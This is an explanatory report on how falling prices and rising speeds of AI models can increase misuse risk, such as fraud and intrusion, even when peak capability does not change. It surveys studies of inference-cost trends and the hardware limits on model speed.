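# Falling cost and rising speed of AI as sources of risk at a fixed level of capability

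## How can AI risk grow when the best model gets no better?

The harm that people can do with an artificial intelligence (AI) system depends on what it can do, what it costs to run and how fast it works. Safety assessments concentrate on what it can do. Developers test whether a new model can help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack, and add safeguards if it can. Prices and speeds also change, sometimes for a model already on sale. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, which made the same abilities cheaper to use.

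Suppose a language model can write fraud messages good enough to fool some of the people who receive them. Each message costs a dollar one year and four cents the next. The messages are no more convincing than before, and the model would get the same score on a test of its abilities in both years. But a fraudster with $1,000 can now send 25,000 messages instead of 1,000, and someone with only $40 can now send 1,000.

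The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* made a version of this argument before language models could write such messages well. It calls a system "efficient" if, once trained, it does a task more quickly or cheaply than a person could, and "scalable" if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. It predicts that such systems will let more people carry out familiar attacks, let them attack more often, and make it worthwhile to attack victims nobody would have bothered with before. Its main example is spear phishing, in which an attacker researches a particular victim and writes a message tailored to them. Spear phishing works better than generic phishing but takes skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between a few good messages and many poor ones. Automation reduces this trade-off. The report compares a machine with a human worker,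 whereas the fraud case above compares a machine with the same machine at a lower price.

### Terms

Inference means running a trained model to produce output, such as a fraud message. Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* lists the standard price of Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, as $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At that rate, a 200-token email costs half a cent to write.

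An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. A fraudster's agent might look up a victim's employer, write to the victim, read the reply and write back. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and alter. Someone who runs such a model on a rented computer pays for the computer but needs no account with the developer, so the developer can't cut them off by closing one.

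AI progress can be measured by peak capability or by cost at fixed capability. Peak capability is the hardest thing the best available model can do, regardless of cost and time, such as breaking into a simulated company network from start to finish. Cost at fixed capability is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given level of performance. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the cheapest model that reaches a chosen score at each date, such as 75% on an exam of PhD-level science questions, and estimates that the price falls about thirteenfold a year. Cottier, in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, observes that a model which reasons at length performs better the more its user spends, and that the same performance soon becomes much cheaper. An assessor who dismisses a dangerous ability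 because it is too expensive to use may therefore have to reassess it within a year or two.

Cost per completed task is everything spent to get one usable result, including failed attempts, tool use and checking. If a message costs four cents and a fraudster throws away three out of every four, each usable message costs sixteen cents, plus the cost of checking. Cost per task can stay flat while token prices drop, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that it recently did, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Cost per task is the figure that matters most to an attacker, who needs usable messages rather than tokens.

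Latency is the time from a request to its result. Throughput is the amount of work all running copies complete per unit of time. If a model takes two minutes to answer a question, its latency is two minutes however many copies are running, but a thousand copies together can answer 500 questions a minute.

### Attempts, chance of success and harm

A short identity connects these quantities to risk:

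expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use it to estimate the harm from misuse, in which a person sets out to do damage with an AI system's help. They apply it to each kind of attack, once with AI and once without, and add up the differences. AI can raise any of the three factors. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker. They call growth in the product of those two "volume uplift", and growth in the chance of success "efficacy uplift".

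The table puts invented figures on the fraud case. Each fraudster has $1,000 to spend.

| Change | Attempts | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, $1 a message | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| More capable model, same price | 1,000 | 1 in 500 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Same model at 4 cents a message | 25,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | $50,000 |
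| Same model at 4 cents, ten fraudsters | 250,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | $500,000 |
| Same model at $1, but quick enough to finish before the bank can warn the victim | 1,000 | 1 in 500 | $2,000 | $4,000 |

Greater capability mainly raises the chance of success and the harm per success, since a better model can fool more people, or people with more to lose. It can also bring in new attackers by letting novices do what used to take training. A lower price raises the number of attempts, because existing fraudsters send more messages and people who could not afford to try before now can. Speed raises the number of attempts only when time is the limit. A fraudster who has spent the whole budget cannot send more messages with a faster model, but one whose email account will be shut down within the hour can. Speed also raises the chance of success when someone is racing to respond, such as a bank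 trying to freeze a payment or a company installing a security fix.

Multiplying the factors treats them as independent, but in practice they affect one another. A fraudster is likely to write to the most promising victims first, so the last of 25,000 messages is less likely to succeed than the first. People and spam filters also learn to recognize similar messages when they receive many of them. Twenty-five times as many attempts should therefore do less than twenty-five times the harm, though how much less depends on the crime.

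A model's risk also depends on how its developer releases it. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service and lower for one with restricted access. The factor can be higher for open weights, because people can copy the model, retrain it, remove its safety training and build it into automated tools. These values are the team's illustrative guesses.

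Some published assessments treat the number of attempts at misuse as fixed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough, using attempts to synthesise a dangerous pathogen as the example. Its model assumes that the number of attempts each year is fixed and that the AI system affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. These simplifications are fair for laboratory work, where skilled people and equipment are scarce, but for email fraud they would leave out the entire effect of price.

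*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on managing the risks of very capable AI, describes an approach in which the developer sets capability thresholds at which misuse could occur. If a model scores below them, the developer argues that misuse is implausible and that no safeguards are needed. This works well when the chance of success is zero, however cheap each attempt becomes. The argument is weaker when the chance is merely small, because a lower cost per attempt allows more attempts. At odds of one in a million, a thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail, but a million should produce about one success.

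### Why price and speed are separate

AI providers sell low prices and high speed separately, and a customer can usually get one by giving up some of the other. According to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, a batch can hold up to 100,000 requests. Most batches finish within an hour, and any still unfinished after 24 hours expire. A full batch that takes an hour has a high throughput, about 28 answers a second, but the customer may wait the whole hour to see any of them. OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ* offers half price to customers who can wait up to 24 hours for results. OpenAI also sells "flex processing", which charges the batch rate for slower and less reliable responses.

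Anthropic's *Fast mode* makes the opposite trade, charging more for faster output. The same model, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities", writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second, though the wait for the first token hardly changes. For Opus 4.8, the fast service costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, double the standard price. For the earlier Opus 4.6, the same gain in speed cost up to six times the standard rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

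The trade-off comes from the hardware. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works through the arithmetic, beginning with the fact that a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory each time it produces a token. One fetch can serve many customers' requests together, so a provider that groups requests spreads the cost among them:

chip time per token = time to produce a token × number of chips ÷ number of requests served together

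A provider can produce each token sooner by dividing the model among more chips. The chips must then exchange partial results, and they sit idle while they wait for them, so each token uses more chip time. Beyond a certain number of chips, the exchanges add more time than the extra chips save, so a given model on given hardware has a top speed that more spending cannot raise. In a simplified version of Erdil's calculation, which leaves out limits on network capacity, running at that top speed costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest way of running the model. Erdil also distinguishes the speed that one user sees from the total demand that the provider serves. A provider can add machines to serve ten times as many users without giving any of them a quicker answer.

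Some attackers will care more about low prices and others about speed. A fraudster sending bulk email can wait an hour and would take the half-price batch. An intruder trying to use a software flaw before its owner fixes it might pay double for the faster service. Cheaper tokens alone would help the fraudster a lot and the intruder less, so anyone forecasting "more AI misuse" has to specify what is improving and which attackers it helps.

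### Claims and objections

Three claims about the effects of cheaper and faster AI need testing. The most direct is that cheaper AI makes some crimes profitable that used to cost more than they earned. *Personhood credentials* (2024), a proposal for letting people prove online that they are human, notes that models are getting cheaper at every level of capability and suggests that this may make attacks more frequent, especially those that succeed through persistence.

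The number of agents may also grow. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. Most would presumably do ordinary work, but the harm identity still applies if we count any action that might go wrong as an "attempt". More actions at the same error rate mean more errors, so a rate that is tolerable at a thousand actions a day may not be at a billion.

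The last claim is that oversight falls behind as AI agents become faster and more numerous, because the number of actions a person can read and approve in an hour stays about the same.

Sceptics of these claims can argue that other costs dominate. A fraudster also needs working email accounts, a way to receive stolen money and a way to avoid arrest, none of which gets cheaper when tokens do. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) accepts that profit-seeking criminals will adopt AI if it saves them enough, but suggests that in phishing the savings may be small next to other bottlenecks. Murray and colleagues' results give this argument some support. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest driver of change in any of their nine attack scenarios, and the reasons given were the risk of detection and a shortage of infrastructure. However, those reasons came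 from language models imitating security experts, and the team presents its figures as illustrations rather than forecasts. The total number of attacks did rise in most of the scenarios, especially in phishing and data theft.

Another objection is that defenders gain equally, since a cheaper model can screen email or search a company's own software for flaws. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines a parallel problem, the falling cost of training a model. It distinguishes an "access effect", in which more people can reach a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", in which the same money buys more performance. The biggest spenders therefore tend to stay ahead, and could use their better models to find and fix weaknesses before others exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work everywhere. In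 biotechnology, for example, attack may be so much easier than defence that even a better model does not offset the attacker's advantage.

The remaining objection is to the premise that cost and capability can be separated. In tests on a simulated corporate network, where an intrusion takes 32 steps, AI agents did better the more tokens they could use. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. They conclude that a capability threshold has to include a token budget, because a model that never completes the intrusion at 100 million tokens might complete it with more. If they are right, an attacker could use a tenfold fall in token prices to buy either ten times as many attempts or one longer attempt for the same money. The longer attempt could succeed where the old budget would have failed, even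 though the model had not changed.

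## How fast is the price of a given level of AI performance falling?

By recent estimates, the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of about 5 to 30 each year. To make these estimates, researchers find the cheapest model at each date that reaches a chosen score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), then fit a trend to the prices.

Suppose that in January only one model scores at least 75%, and it costs 30 cents a question. In March a new model costs 5 cents but scores only 70%, so the price of a 75% score stays at 30 cents. In June another model scores 80% at 10 cents, and the price drops to 10 cents. The cost of a question is the number of tokens the model reads and writes, multiplied by the price of each. The price trend therefore combines price cuts on old models, cheaper new models and models that need fewer tokens.

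Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, applied this method to five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The thirteenfold annual fall mentioned earlier comes from this study, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The annual figure is based on a fall of about 47% a quarter. At that rate, a $100 job costs $53 after three months, $28 after six, $15 after nine and just under $8 after a year, about a thirteenth of the original price.

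The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. According to Roodman and Bye, the price of a newly reached level falls 66% a quarter, a pace that would make it 75 times cheaper in a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology push the price down. The rate also varies by subject. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The fast early decline matters for risk assessment because a dangerous ability that looks too expensive to misuse when it first appears will probably get cheaper fastest soon afterward.

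Roodman and Bye's main example uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam of PhD-level science questions. They estimate that on January 31, 2025, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question with a new OpenAI reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the score for $0.0004 a question, 725 times less. Over 18 months, that is a fall of roughly eightyfold a year, which is typical for a newly reached level of performance and much faster than the average. They call the earlier model o3, but the date they give is the release date of o3-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI released the full o3 in April 2025, so if Roodman and Bye mean that model, the fall took about 15 months.

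### Why the estimates differ

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall, of about five- to tenfold a year. They took Epoch AI's counts of the tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied them by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. They then fitted an equation to the results:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time

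The regression uses a scale that stretches differences between scores near 0% and 100%, because going from 95% to 96% is harder than going from 50% to 51%. The coefficient c is the yearly change in log cost for models with equal scores. It is negative when costs fall, and a given score becomes e^(−c) times cheaper each year. In the main analysis, the team dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer who cared only about score and price would ignore it.

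The cost of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science exam GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on mock papers for a mathematics competition, and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. These estimates are uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 2.4 to 11.5, and the interval for SWE-bench Verified, which is based on 13 data points, is wide enough to include no fall in cost.

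Epoch AI's earlier figures showed much faster declines. It compared prices per token between April 2023 and March 2025, at equal performance on six benchmarks. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a 40-fold annual fall for matching GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimates that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth as much in August 2026 as it had a year before. It uses cost-per-task measurements from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs benchmarks on commercial models and publishes what the tests cost.

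| Study | Period | Price measured | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier analysis | April 2023 to March 2025 | Per token | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Per benchmark run | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | Per benchmark question | 13-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Year to August 2026 | Per benchmark task | About 30-fold |

Much of the gap between the first two rows arises because Epoch AI's earlier analysis compared prices per token, so it missed the growing number of tokens that reasoning models generate. Gundlach and colleagues' method accounts for that growth. They also included nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data starts a year later, after an early period in which prices may have fallen unusually fast. Epoch AI warned that its fastest price falls had all happened in the last year of its data and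 might not continue.

Estimates also depend on which performance levels a study includes. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models by their GPQA Diamond scores, prices fell 31-fold a year in the top group and only 1.7-fold in the bottom group. This agrees with Roodman's finding that prices fall fastest for newly reached levels, so a study that includes more of those levels will report a faster average decline. Dates probably explain some of the remaining difference between estimates, since Gundlach and colleagues' data end before the price cuts of 2026.

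Differences in the annual rate compound. A task that costs $100 today would cost $4 in two years if prices fell fivefold a year, and 59 cents if they fell thirteenfold. A price forecast should therefore use a rate near the top of the range for an ability that appeared last month, and a rate near the bottom for one that has been on sale for two or three years.

### What makes the price fall

Gundlach and colleagues divide the fall into three factors:

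annual fall in price = better algorithms × cheaper chips × stronger competition

For chips, the analysis uses an existing estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, a factor of about 1.4. It uses open-weight models to separate the effect of better algorithms on price from the effect of competition.

A company that keeps its model's weights to itself can charge well above cost until a rival catches up, or below cost while investors cover the losses, so its prices can fall even if running the model takes as much computing as before. Any company with suitable chips can host an open-weight model, and competition among hosts pushes the price close to what the computing costs them. When the price of a given score falls among open-weight models, the likely reason is that reaching it takes less computing or that computing has become cheaper.

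Among these models, the price of a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on the science exam and 4.7-fold on the mathematics papers. After adjusting for cheaper chips, algorithms account for a factor of a little over 3 on both tests. Across all models, the price fell 5.3-fold a year in science and 11.7-fold in mathematics, so competition would account for a factor of about 1.2 in science and 2.5 in mathematics. This split is rough because the confidence intervals overlap a great deal and because a host could sell at a loss to win customers.

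In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, a reader, Nils Lehr, asked how the curve would look if AI companies' losses were added to their prices, and guessed that it would be much flatter. For misuse, this subsidy matters mainly because it affects whether the trend will last. Attackers also pay the subsidised price for as long as investors fund the losses.

"Algorithms" here covers everything that reduces the computing needed to reach a given score. Smaller models are a large part of this. Once a big model can solve a type of problem, a developer can train a smaller one to imitate its written reasoning, which is called distillation. Many newer models are also "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, mixtures of experts made up much of the best-value group of open-weight models at moderate and high cost, while conventional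 designs remained better value at low cost.

Models can also reach an answer in fewer tokens. Jean-Stanislas Denain, in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, but the total cost was still about two-thirds lower.

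Better serving software lets the same chips produce more tokens. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model, under human direction, rewrote kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. According to *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the gain in token generation came from speculative decoding, which quickly drafts several tokens ahead for the main model to check together.

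### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI announced these savings together with an 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna and a 20% cut for the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra. Even if the two savings compound, they lower costs by only about 30%, which is too little to explain Luna's cut. Older savings and competition may each explain some of the difference. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

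Three weeks later OpenAI cut the price of Sol, the most powerful model in the family, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). In November both companies replaced their top models with cheaper new versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price 20% below that of Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's price list shows the same reduction from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

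| Date in 2026 | Model | Old price, read / written | New price, read / written |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 / $6.00 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.1, then 5.2 | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |
| November | GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |

All prices are per million tokens. The first three rows are the cleanest examples of cost falling at fixed capability, because the model stayed the same. Prices fell further at the bottom of the market. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a public log of model prices, noted in November that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each had a small model at $0.10 for tokens read and $0.50 for tokens written, one-eightieth of Fable 5.2's price.

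Some of the discounts were temporary. OpenAI labelled Sol's new price promotional and set it to end on November 30, although by then the newer GPT-6.2 Sol cost half as much. Google sold two of its Gemini 4 models at $2 and $10 until the end of November and scheduled both prices to double on December 1. Such increases raise the price of a given level of performance only if no other model offers that performance for less.

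For agents, the price of "cached input" can matter more than the prices in the table. Cached input is text the model has already processed, which providers can store and charge less for using again. Agents reuse a lot of text because, at every step, the model needs the whole record of the job so far, including the instructions, the files the agent has opened and the results of its tools. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 kept its predecessor's base price, while Anthropic cut the price of reused text. According to the news site Forkast, that rate fell from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens, and Anthropic expected the change to save about 25% on typical work and up to 45% on agent tasks with a lot of context. With Fable 5.2, the rate fell again, to $0.20.

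Suppose an agent takes 50 steps. At each step it reads 2,000 new tokens, rereads everything from the earlier steps and writes 500 tokens. By the end it has read 100,000 new tokens, reread 2.45 million and written 25,000. The next table shows the cost, excluding the extra fee for storing text.

| Model | New text | Reread text | Written text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $1.00 | $2.45 | $1.25 | $4.70 |
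| Fable 5.1 | $1.00 | $0.61 | $1.25 | $2.86 |
| Fable 5.2 | $0.80 | $0.49 | $1.00 | $2.29 |

Rereading makes up more than half of the first bill. The total then falls by 51% over two releases, while the advertised prices fall by 20%. If all rereading were charged at Fable 5's full input price, the job would cost almost $27.

The discount on cached input can greatly reduce the cost of running a model. Artificial Analysis paid $2,407 to run its benchmarks on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to a chart that Willison reproduces. Of that, $264 went to rereading about 2.6 billion cached tokens at $0.10 per million. At the normal input price of $2 per million, the same rereading would have cost about $5,300, more than twice the entire bill. A price study that ignores cached input can therefore badly misestimate the cost of running agents. Gundlach and colleagues left it out for the science exam,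 where models reread very little, but included it for SWE-bench Verified, where it was a significant part of the cost.

### The newest models cost more to run

The price of the best available performance, by contrast, has risen. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. If a given amount of computing becomes ten times cheaper but the next gain in score takes a hundred times as much computing, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. OpenAI, for example, spent about $3,000 per task running a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

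Some of the apparent progress in AI comes from spending more. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and coding. Launch prices in 2026 also fit this pattern. According to the software firm CloudZero, GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token at its release in September as GPT-5.6 Sol did at its promotional rate.

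The philosopher Toby Ord sees a lasting problem here. His *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) starts from the work of METR, a group that measures how long a task AI agents can handle. METR rates each task by how long it takes a person, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord divides the cost of reaching a time horizon by the length of that horizon to get a kind of hourly wage for the model.

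A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour on this measure. At their cheapest, the models on METR's chart cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, but they became far more expensive near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full 90-minute time horizon. Since models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, Ord concludes that practical use will fall further behind what the best models can do in tests.

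Ord calls this moderate evidence and lists its weaknesses. The chart covers only a few models. The most expensive were OpenAI's, and METR appears to have estimated their costs from the prices of an older model, so the true costs could be several times lower.

Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. Training is a one-time cost that a developer can spread over all its customers, but every long output adds a new cost. In the reply that includes the FrontierMath example, Denain accepts much of this and agrees that the hardest new tasks are expensive at first, but disagrees about how long they stay expensive. The models in Ord's comparison were all among the best available when they came out, so it can't show what the same work costs a year later. Denain estimates that the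 cost of a given level of performance falls "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that takes a $50,000 run today would cost $5,000 next year and $500 the year after.

Denain also cautions that below some size, a model may be too small to work well as a general agent, however well its developer distils it, which would slow the fall in price. Denain adds that heavily distilled models seem to fail more easily on unfamiliar tasks and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall may not carry over to real work.

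Present evidence favors Denain's side of the argument about persistence. The price studies that include 2026 data found prices falling faster than the five- to tenfold a year Denain assumed, and OpenAI and Anthropic cut the prices of their top models within months of launch. Ord's point still holds for new abilities. When a model first becomes able to do something dangerous, only governments, companies and well-funded criminals may be able to afford to use it at full strength. A hundredfold fall in price, enough to turn a $5,000 attack into a $50 one, takes nearly three years if prices fall fivefold a year and under two years if they fall thirteenfold.

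### From benchmark answers to finished work

All of these studies price answers to test questions, and the cost of finished work can follow a different trend. Token prices are a particularly poor guide to that cost. In Willison's comparison, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 cost the same per token for short prompts, but at the same reasoning setting Luna costs about 10 cents per Artificial Analysis task and Haiku about 25 cents. Haiku also scores higher, so buyers have to consider cost and quality together. CloudZero reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that pricing tokens "doesn't make any sense" and that customers should compare the price per completed task.

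OpenAI's own figures on that basis are close to the benchmark trend. OpenAI states that Luna matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6 cents on the dollar per task, which is a seventeenfold fall. But these tasks still come from tests, in which a program or an answer key does the marking at almost no cost. In ordinary work, someone has to check the result and throw away the failures:

cost per usable result = (cost of running the model + cost of checking) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

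If an attempt costs $1 to run, half of all attempts succeed, and an employee spends $5 worth of time checking each one, a usable result costs $12. If the model becomes thirteen times cheaper and nothing else changes, a usable result still costs about $10.15, only 15% less. Checking is likely to remain necessary for some time. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its staff's real work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*Our latest work*, 2026).

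When checking is automatic, the user gets almost all of the benefit of the fall in price. If a test costs one cent instead of $5, the same thirteenfold cut lowers the cost of a usable result from $2.02 to about 17 cents. The results of some misuse can be checked automatically. An intruder's code either opens the target system or fails to, and a fraudster can send every message without reading it and see who replies.

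## How much faster are models getting, and what limits their speed?

Models of a given ability are getting much faster, though perhaps not as quickly as they are getting cheaper. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Luna is nearly nine times as fast as similarly capable models that were among the best a year earlier, and that the cost per task fell seventeenfold over the same year. These figures come from one developer's comparison involving its own product. The best models at each date seem to have sped up far less.

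### Reading and writing

A language model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once because they are all available from the start. It normally writes its response one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. During prompt processing, a single fetch of the model's parameters from memory serves thousands of tokens, so the main limit is how fast the chips can calculate. During writing, each fetch yields only one token per user, and the chips spend much of their time idle while data arrives from memory.

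Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example using Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so reading them all once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. If 100 users each send an 8,000-token prompt and receive a 1,000-token answer, the rack can process all 800,000 prompt tokens in about a tenth of a second, but writing the 100,000 answer tokens takes about nine-tenths of a second.

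The rack also keeps a key-value cache for each user, which holds the results of processing earlier text and makes the discount on cached input possible. The chips have to read the cache for every new token, and users with different conversations can't share one. In Epoch AI's example, each user's cache is about 0.28 gigabytes. An agent with 128,000 tokens of context would need about 4 gigabytes, so with 120 such agents, the chips would have to read as much data from the caches as from the model's parameters.

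Epoch AI's formulas also show the trade-off in serving more users together. The table applies the formulas to the same prompts and answers, assuming that the rack processes new prompts while it waits for memory.

| Users served together | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 1,740 | 380 | 667,000 |

Going from 100 users to 870 reduces each user's speed by about 30%, but the rack produces six times as many tokens, so each token costs about a sixth as much. Past 870 users, calculation becomes the limit, and adding more users slows everyone down without making tokens any cheaper.

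These speeds are theoretical maximums. Epoch AI compared its formulas with measurements of real systems and found that the systems achieved only about 30% of the advertised memory speed and lost about 5 milliseconds at every step to overheads such as communication between chips. That delay alone would limit each user to about 200 tokens a second if every step produced one token.

### Ways to write faster

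Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one step of a large model. A small model first drafts, say, four tokens, and the large model checks them all together, much as it would process a prompt. If the first three pass, the large model keeps them and replaces the fourth with its own token. One fetch of the large model's parameters then produces four tokens instead of one. Epoch AI estimates that the best versions triple writing speed when memory is the limit. A rack's total output rises less, by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because prompts take as long to process as before.

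Many newer models use extra modules, called multi-token prediction heads, instead of a separate small model to draft several tokens ahead for the main model to check. Diffusion language models start with a rough version of a whole block of text, rather than writing one token at a time, and revise it over several passes. This saves time if there are fewer passes than tokens.

Another approach is to put the memory on the chip itself, as the companies Groq and Cerebras do. Most AI chips keep a model's parameters in separate memory modules. According to *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, Groq's chip can move data at 150 terabytes a second, roughly 15 times as fast as Nvidia's B200. But on-chip memory holds much less than separate modules, so a large model has to be spread across many chips.

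A model can also finish sooner by writing less. In the FrontierMath example from the last section, GPT-5.2 used less than an eighth as many tokens as o4-mini, so at the same writing speed it would have needed less than an eighth of the time. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.6's efficiency to "a more direct path through work" and to better management of context, which helps agents avoid repeating steps. But a model that writes twice as fast and uses three times as many tokens takes 50% longer to answer.

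Smaller models are usually faster as well as cheaper, because the chips have fewer parameters to read from memory. A customer who switches to a newer, smaller model of equal ability can get a quicker answer for less money, without paying for a fast mode. This helps explain how speed at a fixed level of ability can rise while prices fall.

### Speeds and fast modes in 2026

The next table gives output speeds for models on sale in 2026. The first four speeds come from Epoch AI's spot checks of a service that routes requests to many providers.

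| Model | Date in 2026 | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 30–35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | May | About 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 40–45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May | 50–60 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | August | About 120 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August | About 340 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | August | Up to 750 |

Artificial Analysis measured the speed of Gemini 3.7 Flash. Terra's figure in the table is based on PYMNTS's *Speed Becomes the Product as OpenAI and Google Sell Faster AI*, which reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash is nearly three times as fast as Terra. People read about four or five words a second, so even the slowest of these models writes several times faster than people read. Epoch AI observed in 2025 that reading speed had once been the test of whether a model was fast enough, but that agents had made this test obsolete.

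OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists the speeds that OpenAI guarantees to large business customers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it guarantees a median of more than 80 tokens a second, 99% of the time. For five earlier models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, it guarantees more than 50. GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, has the same guarantee as Sol. These are minimums and the true speeds may be higher, but they don't show a steady rise in the speed of OpenAI's leading models.

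Extra speed has become cheaper. Anthropic's premium for it fell between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's terms improved as well. In April, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI ships GPT-5.5 as agentic AI race turns into a weekly sprint*, OpenAI's coding tool Codex offered 1.5 times the speed at 2.5 times the cost. In its July 30 announcement, OpenAI offered Sol at up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price, matching Anthropic's terms for Opus 4.8. At that time, a million output tokens from Sol cost $60 in Fast mode. An agent that writes 2.5 times as fast at double the price per token uses up a fixed budget five times as fast while it is writing.

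Two weeks later OpenAI previewed Ultrafast mode, which runs Sol on Cerebras chips. *OpenAI launches Ultrafast GPT-5.6 Sol for businesses* (Mitchell, 2026) reports speeds of up to 14 times the standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. Only selected customers could use it, and Collab365's *A 14x faster model tier is coming* notes that OpenAI had published no price. Ultrafast shows that a large model can run far faster than it does for most customers, but it gives little indication of what that speed would cost an ordinary buyer or an attacker.

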